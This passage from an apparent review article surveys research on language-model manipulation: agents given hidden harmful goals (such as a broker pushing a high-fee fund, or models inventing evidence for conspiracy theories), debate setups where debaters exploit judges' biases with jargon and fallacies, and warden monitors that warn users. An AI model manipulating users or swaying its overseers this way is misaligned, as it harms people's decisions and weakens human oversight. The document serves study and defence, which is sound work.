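In public policy, the two instructions produced no significant difference on any of the four outcomes, although one of them more than tripled the cue rate. In finance, the only significant difference was that the model told to use cues more often strengthened people's existing preferences (49% compared with 42%). Health was the main exception, where the model flipped significantly more people when told to use cues. This broadly fits Sabour and colleagues' finding that a list of manipulation strategies added little to the effect of a hidden target.

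Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the listener agreeing with the model and acting accordingly, but maligning outsiders and casting doubt on the listener's sources were associated with more belief change. The latest version of the paper corrects these figures after the team found an error in how it had filtered the data.

These correlations still call for caution because the researchers did not adjust them for multiple testing. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, and one or two would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. The correlations also don't show what the cues caused. A model may appeal to fear when a listener is already resisting, and fear would then correlate with failure even if it helped a little.

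A larger problem is that the efficacy measure also counts honest persuasion. If the agent accurately explained inflation to someone who hadn't considered it, and she moved her money, she would count as a flip. The researchers say the measure shows how persuasive the model is compared with the cards. They suggest the model did so well in finance because a conversation let people engage with the technical details. If so, some of those flips would be welcome. No group in the human experiment talked to an agent instructed simply to help people decide. Such a group would show how many people change their minds after a fair discussion.

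Results also depended on what the model was compared with and where participants lived. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group, so the model looks weaker on health. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. A bank that tested its agent only on British customers would know little about its effects elsewhere.

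In the finance task, participants' impressions would not have shown which model had been told to manipulate them. They rated how far the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves. The model told to manipulate scored 3.82 out of 5, and the model told only to persuade scored 3.80.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In all those conversations with real people, the model was told to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) looked for persuasive techniques in ordinary conversations, where the model had no such instructions. The researchers took 40 popular questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and explanations of how things work. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, using a language model to play the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional. For comparison, they told the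 models to be persuasive in some of the simulations.

Without that instruction, 7,654 of the 7,657 replies they analysed contained at least one persuasive technique. The list of 40 techniques was broad enough to include encouragement and logical appeal. Logical appeal was the most common, appearing in 68.9% of replies, followed by framing in 34.3%. An agent that tells the saver she should avoid large losses because she needs her money in three years would therefore count as using a persuasive technique, even though leaving out that reasoning would make its advice worse.

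The figures of 8.8% and nearly 100% differ mostly because Akbulut and colleagues counted only techniques they considered harmful, while Poungpeth and colleagues counted any technique that might persuade. Poungpeth and colleagues also point out that finding a technique in a message doesn't establish that the message persuaded anyone.

The audit is more informative about how replies vary with the topic, the model and the instructions. In conversations about mental health, encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies, compared with 19.6% overall. Encouragement may be what a distressed person needs, but the researchers warn that it could also validate harmful beliefs. Qwen3 relied more on affirmation and positive emotion than the other models, and Claude Sonnet 4 more on logic and evidence. When the researchers told models to be persuasive, prompts for the user to reflect fell by 17.6 percentage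 points to 3.7% of replies. That drop could be a useful warning sign, since an agent that stops asking users what they think is probably trying to persuade them.

The researchers also analysed 372 popular Reddit comments on the same questions. Only 63.4% contained any of the 40 techniques, and people used more negative emotion and personal testimony than the models did. But a short comment has fewer chances to include a technique than a long reply does, so the comparison is better evidence of differences in style than in pressure. Because the users were simulated, the audit also can't show whether anybody's mind changed.

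### Predicting how far a listener will move

Many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases, try to identify manipulation from text alone. DarkBench, published in 2025, tests language models for dark patterns, which are design tricks that lead users to do things they didn't intend. Other benchmarks use dialogue from films, courtroom transcripts or reality television. Text benchmarks are cheap to run and make models easy to compare, but most involve no listener whose beliefs could change.

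Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, checked such methods against real people. In their study, 1,035 British and American participants each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. In some conversations the agent had a hidden aim, either harmful (such as getting the user to spend more) or beneficial. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

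The researchers then scored every conversation using prompts from four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. Shen and colleagues stress that the detectors can still be useful, because finding a manipulative tactic is a different task from predicting its effect.

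They also asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the participant's final rating. The predicted and actual changes correlated at between 0.38 and 0.46, which is much better than the detectors did, but the errors were large. The best model, GPT-4o, was off by 14.3 points on average. Always predicting no change would have given an average error of just under 16 points, because that is how far beliefs moved on average. Llama 3.1 70B did worse than that without information about the participant, with an average error of 16.6 points. Giving the models participants' demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference.

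Better predictors would help screen agents before release, but they wouldn't identify manipulation, since a fair conversation can also produce a large change. Persuaders could also use them to choose each reply, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their reward model.

### Arguing for the true side and the false side

Another approach is to randomly assign an agent to argue for either a true claim or a false one, then compare how persuasive it is in each case. If listeners respond to good reasons, the agent should be more persuasive when the claim is true. This test fits accounts on which manipulation is influence that fails to track reasons, such as Gorin's and, with some adjustment, Klenk's. A method that works equally well for any conclusion evidently doesn't depend on whether there are good reasons for that conclusion.

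Researchers have run this test several times, including in the experiments on conspiracy theories, where GPT-4o, when allowed to invent evidence, was about as persuasive arguing for the theories as against them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which humans were significantly more persuasive when they argued for true claims than for false ones, while language models were not.

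The human persuaders did worst when they argued for claims they knew to be false, but this may not mean that people's arguments track the truth better. The paper suggests that they may have found it hard to deceive, in which case the speaker's discomfort might protect a listener more than her own judgement does. The form of the influence also matters. Bare hints moved participants from true claims to false ones as often as from false to true, and the truth gained an advantage only when people had a conversation.

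An agent could pass this test and still manipulate people. Suppose it raises belief in true claims by 12 points and in false ones by 4. It might have produced this 8-point gap by refusing to argue properly for the false claims and using guilt and false deadlines to promote the true ones. An agent with safeguards against falsehood but none against pressure would behave much like this.

The test also needs claims with known answers, and no single answer to the saver's question is right for everybody. An auditor could invent customers for whom one fund is clearly better and have volunteers play them. The auditor would then tell the agent to recommend the better fund to some and the worse fund to others. If the agent persuaded both groups equally often, the bank could not rely on its customers to notice bad advice.

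### Disclosing the goal and the methods

Another test is to tell the listener what the agent was trying to do and how, then ask for her view again. If she returns to her earlier view, the agent's influence probably depended on her not knowing this. The test fits Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation as hidden influence.

The closest experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), made the disclosure beforehand. It had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it using facts and evidence. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw a notice that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to conceal its goal. The chatbot was not told which group a person was in.

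| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| Notice that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same notice, with the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain notice probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of every group, including those who saw no notice, said they had talked to an AI chatbot. People who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also wrote slightly more messages than those without a notice, so leaving early does not explain the smaller effect.

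This doesn't show that half of the original effect was manipulation, because the notice revealed that someone had ordered the chatbot to hide its purpose, and a sensible person might then discount even its good arguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the goal, the method and the concealment only together, so they can't say which mattered. They also chose issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and they warn that people may get used to such notices.

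Disclosing afterwards would test something slightly different, namely whether listeners choose to keep a view they have already formed. None of the studies described here reports exactly this test. Shen and colleagues, for example, revealed the agent's hidden aim at the end of each session, after collecting the final ratings. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a related design in which some participants see annotations of a manipulative agent's tactics before they rate their belief again.

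A proper version would need a comparison group that answers the question again without the disclosure, since people's answers change over time anyway. Suppose the saver's confidence in the risky fund rises from 40 to 60 during the conversation, then falls to 45 once she learns of the bank's instruction. If the comparison group stays at 60, the disclosure has removed three-quarters of the effect.

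Announced flattery passes this test easily, because the saver knew about it and bought the fund anyway. One-sided facts might also pass, because learning that the bank wanted to sell the risky fund doesn't tell her about the 35% loss. She may still decide that the 9% return is a good reason to buy, whoever mentioned it. The bank could also describe its goal misleadingly, say as "helping customers grow their savings". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

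### Comparing with a considered view

The remaining test, Tarsney's standard, depends on what the listener would have concluded with full information and enough time. No study described here has run it in full. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) comes closest, using deliberative polls as a substitute. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens states its opinions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers again.

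Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls and had 4,088 other Americans each talk to one of six language models about either a set of those proposals or travel. The models had no instructions to persuade. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two changes were positively associated, both for proposals about American politics and for proposals about chatbots. The researchers found no evidence of an association among people who had talked about travel.

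This is some of the best evidence that ordinary conversations with language models can move people in a direction they might endorse. But the conversations only partly matched the polls, which had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The conversations left the gap about the same. The researchers suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this.

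They also warn that an agent can match the outcome of a poll without matching the process behind it. For example, it could score well by using guilt to push people towards the view they would have reached by deliberating.

An agent can also match the expected average while steering the wrong people. Suppose 70 out of 100 savers would choose the stable fund after a week with the full record and an independent adviser. An agent that sends 70 of them to that fund matches the total, but it may have sent the wrong 70, including people who won't need their money for thirty years. Tarsney's standard concerns what each listener would endorse, so the auditor would have to compare people with similar needs.

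He would also have to use separate groups for the conversation and the week of study, because a saver who did both would read the record already knowing the agent's arguments. Somebody would have to choose the record, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no choice is entirely neutral, even in the polls, whose organisers take great care over balance.

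## Opposing debaters and warning systems

Testing an agent helps the saver only if the bank acts on the results. A second program could also help her during the conversation by arguing against the agent or warning her about its tactics.

### The debate proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Developers often rely on people to judge what a model does, but some tasks are too complicated for a person to judge directly. In the debate game, two agents take turns making short statements about a question, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The agents learn by playing against copies of themselves.

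Suppose the bank's agent recommends the risky fund to the saver and cites its average return of 9%. A second agent that wins if she rejects the recommendation has a strong incentive to mention the 35% loss, so she doesn't need to know about it or think to ask. An opponent could also help with the sixty claims if some were false, by picking out the weakest one for her to check.

Irving and colleagues describe this advantage using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who examines an answer directly can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger.

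The judge can evaluate an argument too long to check in full because she follows only the disputed part. If a recommendation rests on ten claims, each of which rests on ten more, each of which rests on another ten, checking every claim at the lowest level would mean checking 1,000. In a debate, the opponent disputes one claim at each level, so the judge has to check only one of the 1,000. If that claim is true, the opponent loses, because it could have attacked any of the others.

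In a first experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels, and the agents competed to convince it. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. But an agent can't flatter a digit classifier or confuse it with jargon. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls the results promising and asks whether debate would also work for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people could judge debaters who are better at persuasion and deception than they are.

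### What the judge has to do

The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Whether this is true depends on the judge as well as the debaters, because she has to recognise valid refutations and reject bad objections to true claims.

A simple model shows how much depends on her. Let $e$ be the probability that an opponent finds and explains the flaw in a false argument, and $r$ the probability that the judge accepts that explanation. Let $f$ be the probability that she accepts a bad objection to a true argument. If a debater wins whenever the judge accepts no objection, then:

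$$P(\text{liar wins}) = 1 - er, \qquad P(\text{honest debater wins}) = 1 - f$$

Honesty is the better strategy only if $er > f$. With $e = 0.9$, $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.15$, a liar wins 28% of the time and an honest debater 85%. If the debaters use technical language that makes good objections harder to follow and bad ones sound stronger, $r$ could fall to 0.5 and $f$ rise to 0.4. The liar would then win 55% of the time and the honest debater 60%, so training on these verdicts would favour honesty only slightly, even though the opponent is as good at finding flaws as before ($e$ is unchanged).

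The opponent may also fail to find the flaw in a false argument, because a long argument can contain an error that neither debater could locate with any practical amount of computation. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, sets out the assumptions and further research that debate would need before a developer could use it to argue that a system is safe.

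### Experiments in which debate helped

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with human debaters. Judges answered questions about a long passage they had not read. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and both could show the judge short quotations from the passage. For comparison, other judges heard from a single expert, who argued for the right answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one expert.

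Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were 88% accurate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges were 76% accurate, compared with 48% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, as one would expect if extra skill helps the honest side more than the dishonest one.

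People often already have opinions about the claims they judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people to assess claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Judges who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides were up to about ten percentage points more accurate than those who talked to one adviser. On COVID-19, people with mainstream views gained about 15 points, while sceptics gained less than five.

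These comparisons with a single adviser are encouraging for the saver, who currently hears only from the bank's agent. But the experiments didn't test what happens when one debater deliberately exploits weaknesses in the judge's reasoning.

### Debaters who exploit the judge's biases

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had language models write debates about four detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The thief is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave marks in carpet. The innocent suspect is Colonel Barrow, who went to a restroom near the bedroom and wore a suit with large pockets.

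Each debater gave an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal, under instructions not to invent evidence. For each story, the researchers made one plain debate and 16 altered ones, in which one side used one of four styles in both its argument and its rebuttal. They applied each style to the true side and to the false side, in two versions each. This made 68 debates across all the stories, including the plain ones.

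They then asked people to judge one debate each, without reading the story, and paid a bonus for identifying the culprit. The analysis covers 369 judges. The first speaker won 66.9% of the time when that speaker's side had the altered style, and 49.7% when the opponent's side had it. Half of this difference is the average shift towards the altered side:

$$\frac{66.9 - 49.7}{2} = 8.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

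The 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so the overall effect is statistically significant. The estimates for individual styles are much less certain, because only 72 to 76 people judged debates with each one:

| Style | What the altered side did | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one of its early points | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
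| Fallacies | Used one of seven fallacies, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Gave a second reason, with supporting facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single style had a significant effect, and the study found no evidence that the styles differed in strength. "Verbosity" is a questionable name for the last style, because it added a relevant reason as well as extra words. One judge who read a verbose case against Colonel Barrow was persuaded by his large pockets, the extra reason the researchers had listed, so the judge may have been responding to evidence rather than length.

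The first speaker won 70.8% of the plain debates, slightly more than when the first speaker used an altered style. Compared with the plain debates, the styles seem to have helped only the second speaker. Only 72 judges assessed plain debates, so this puzzling result could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that any debater can gain 8.6 points by adding jargon.

The researchers also selected the altered debates for their effect. They showed each one to six language models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The results therefore describe styles that had already swayed a model, and typical jargon might have less effect. But training a debater to win would also select for whatever sways the judge, so the filter makes the experiment more like the situation Irving and colleagues had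 in mind.

### Noticing the bias, and speaking first

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed biased arguing. Of those who read altered debates, 55% said they had, but so did 49% of those who read unaltered ones. Only 30% correctly identified which side was biased, and 11% identified the style.

Judges who identified the biased side chose it less often than other judges did (48% compared with 63%). This may mean that noticing a trick helps people resist it. But they answered the question about bias after choosing a side, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. They were also barely more accurate about the culprit (52% were right, compared with 51% of the rest). The altered side was telling the truth in half of the altered debates, so a judge who rejects every case that uses a trick will also reject some true ones.

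Speaking order appeared to matter more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker, but their design can't separate the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories. In two stories, the side accusing the culprit always spoke first, and in the other two it always spoke second. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair of stories, and 51% and 29% in the second pair. Speaking first may help, or the second pair of mysteries may have been harder. Repeating each debate with the speaking order reversed would help settle this.

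Liu and colleagues also suggest directing judges towards physical evidence. Judges who relied on it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else who explained a verdict. Most of this difference comes from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the missing quarterback story, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. When one side had an altered style, judges who cited physical evidence still chose that side 69% of the time, so relying on evidence didn't obviously make them less responsive to style.

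### Can both sets of results be right?

The earlier experiments tested whether judges do better with a debate than without one, while Liu and colleagues tested whether changing one debater's style alters the verdict. A debate could raise a judge's accuracy a good deal and still leave her susceptible to jargon. Liu and colleagues had no group that heard only one side, so their results can't show whether debate makes people more or less vulnerable to these styles than a single adviser does.

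However, judges of the plain detective debates were right only about 51% of the time, no better than guessing. The debates failed to help them find the truth even without an added trick.

One likely reason is that an honest debater in the reading experiments could often quote a passage that supported the right answer, while the detective stories contain clues that fit more than one suspect. The researchers also chose the innocent suspect whom the most readers had thought guilty. A debate can draw a judge's attention to the important clue, but it can't make that clue conclusive.

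The opponents also had less chance to respond. When Liu and colleagues altered one side's speeches, they left the other side's as they were in the plain debate, so nobody pointed out the false dilemma or translated the jargon into plain language. An opponent who could do so might have reduced the effect, and exposing such moves is a large part of an opponent's role. The study shows that judges don't reliably see through these styles unaided, but it doesn't test how well a skilled opponent can expose them.

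Khan and colleagues made both debaters more persuasive, while Liu and colleagues altered only one. If both sides use the same trick, its effects may partly cancel out. A trick does the most damage to debate when it helps liars more than honest debaters. Liu and colleagues' main estimate combines its effect for liars with its effect for honest debaters.

The saver's question partly resembles both kinds of experiment. The 35% loss is like a decisive quotation, because the opponent can mention it and she can look it up. Deciding whether that loss should matter more to her than inflation is more like weighing ambiguous clues. An opposing agent would probably help her a good deal in learning facts that the bank's agent left out, but less in deciding how much weight to give them.

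### An adviser who watches the conversation

A full debate would turn a short request for advice into a much longer exchange. A second model could instead read the conversation and send a warning only when it detects a problem. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) call such a model a warden in *LLM Wardens*. After each of the agent's messages, the warden either sends the user a private note or does nothing. It can't block the agent or read its hidden reasoning, and the user can ignore it.

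The researchers tested a warden with 120 people. Each participant did four tasks, either with a warden throughout or with none. Half of the conversations were with an honest agent and half with one that had a hidden goal. In one task, participants tried to maximise their return by choosing between three simulated funds, and the dishonest agent was a broker who pushed a worse fund that paid him a high fee. In the others, participants hired a job candidate, chose a business plan, or decided which files a coding assistant could read.

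| | No warden | With warden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants did what the dishonest agent wanted | 65.4% | 30.4% | −35.0 points |
| Participants made the choice that the honest agent supported | – | – | −8.6 points |

The warden reduced the dishonest broker's success by 45 points. The reduction was 39 points for file access, 38 for the business plan and 19 for hiring, though the hiring result was not statistically significant. The warden (Gemini 2.5 Flash) was an older and weaker model than the agent it watched (Gemini 3 Flash), so a warden doesn't have to be as capable as the agent to be useful.

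Some of the warden's notes were specific. When the broker talked down expected returns to promote his fund, the warden told the participant that her calculations were sound and that she should stick to them. In simulations where language models played the users, full notes protected them much better than a fixed warning that gave no explanation. It is still uncertain whether explanations matter as much to people, because simulated users followed the warden's advice more closely than real users did.

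### The cost to honest advice

The 8.6-point drop shows that the warden also led some people away from good advice. In the fund task, it sometimes treated an honest agent's emphasis on the best expected return as possible manipulation, and encouraged the worry of participants who already feared the worst outcome. In hiring, it mistook an ordinary discussion of a candidate's weaknesses for steering.

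Some of the lost "successes" did no harm. When the honest coding assistant asked to read a folder, people with a warden often offered to share only the files it needed, arguably a better decision. With the business plan, the warden moved people who had an honest agent towards the best option. The average therefore combines larger losses in some tasks with benefits in others.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common dishonest agents are. Let $p$ be the share of conversations in which the agent has a harmful hidden goal. If the study's averages held elsewhere, the warden would prevent as many bad decisions as it caused when:

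$$35.0\,p = 8.6\,(1 - p), \qquad p \approx 0.20$$

In the experiment, half the agents were dishonest, so the warden did far more good than harm. If only one agent in ten were dishonest, a warden would prevent about 3.5 successful manipulations per 100 conversations, but also about 7.7 good decisions. This calculation counts all decisions equally, but a saver might accept a few missed opportunities to avoid one ruinous loss. She might also use a warden only when the agent's owner has something to sell.

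Designers could also reduce false alarms. In the simulations, warden models differed in how well they stopped manipulation without harming honest agents, and Wachowiak and colleagues plan to train models specifically for this role. The most capable wardens cut dishonest agents' success from 34.7% to 10.8%, and the weakest cut it to 13.5%. Because this difference is small, designers would probably gain more by improving how well wardens recognise honest advice than by improving how well they stop manipulators.

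### Exposing tactics on the screen

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests warnings placed in the chat window. All 488 participants asked for advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who wants help with money towards high-risk decisions. About half used an ordinary window. The others saw a notice after the agent's third reply, warning that it might be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each suspect reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant words, named the tactic, and explained how it might work and which hidden aim it might serve.

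On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the agent's aim with the ordinary window and 3.3 points with the warnings, a reduction of 78%. This effect seems larger than that of the notice in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, which halved the shift, but their chatbot argued about public policy with facts and evidence rather than manipulative tactics.

The researchers classified how participants who saw warnings resisted the agent in 1,927 messages. Participants challenged the agent's claims or reasoning in 28.4% of the messages and its motives in only 4.6%. About 40% of the messages showed no resistance. Participants who resisted less tended to move further towards the agent's aim, but those who resisted most may have been harder to persuade from the start.

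Before writing each reply, the agent planned which tactic and hidden aim to use, and the interface based its warnings on that plan. Ordinary customers would not have this information, because a bank that wanted to manipulate them would be unlikely to share its agent's plans. The researchers had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them agreed only moderately when they labelled 100 replies (κ between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance), and a language model's agreement with them was close to chance (0.01 to 0.11).

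The warden managed without such access, perhaps because its task was easier. It didn't have to pick the right tactic from a list of 17. It could help the saver by telling her to keep to her own calculation, even if it misidentified the pressure she was under.

### Did people learn to distrust good arguments?

Participants who saw the DISARM warnings trusted the agent less in almost every respect. They rated its good intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and considered it less ethical, less reliable and less capable. Their distrust was deserved, but nobody in the study talked to an honest agent, so the results don't show whether the warnings would also have made people reject good advice.

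Trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups, but the researchers measured it after telling everyone that the agent had been manipulative, which probably caused most of the fall. Only the belief that assistants have their users' best interests at heart fell further among people who had seen warnings. This could be healthy caution, or the beginning of a distrust that makes honest agents less useful.

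The warden study is better evidence on this point because it included honest agents. It suggests that warnings also reduce the influence of good advice, though much less than they reduce the influence of bad advice. Neither study included the hardest case, an honest agent that makes its point vividly. A warden might detect fearmongering in the accurate appeal to fear, in which the agent asks the saver to imagine finding only £13,000 in her account. It might also classify the one-sided facts as harmless, because that conversation contains no guilt, flattery or deadline.

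Like a grader, the warden would be more helpful in both conversations if it had the funds' full records. It could then tell the saver that the £13,000 fairly describes the worst year, or that the agent has left that year out. An auditor could have the agent recommend the better fund to some volunteers and the worse fund to others, with a warden for half of each group. This would test whether the warden makes people better at choosing or just less willing to follow advice.

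The saver would also need to know who runs the warden. If the bank supplies it, the instruction that shaped the agent's recommendation could also shape the warnings, and if the warden gave no warning, the recommendation would look safe. Even weak models offered substantial protection in the simulations, so she could perhaps run a small one on her own computer, which would also keep her financial details private.
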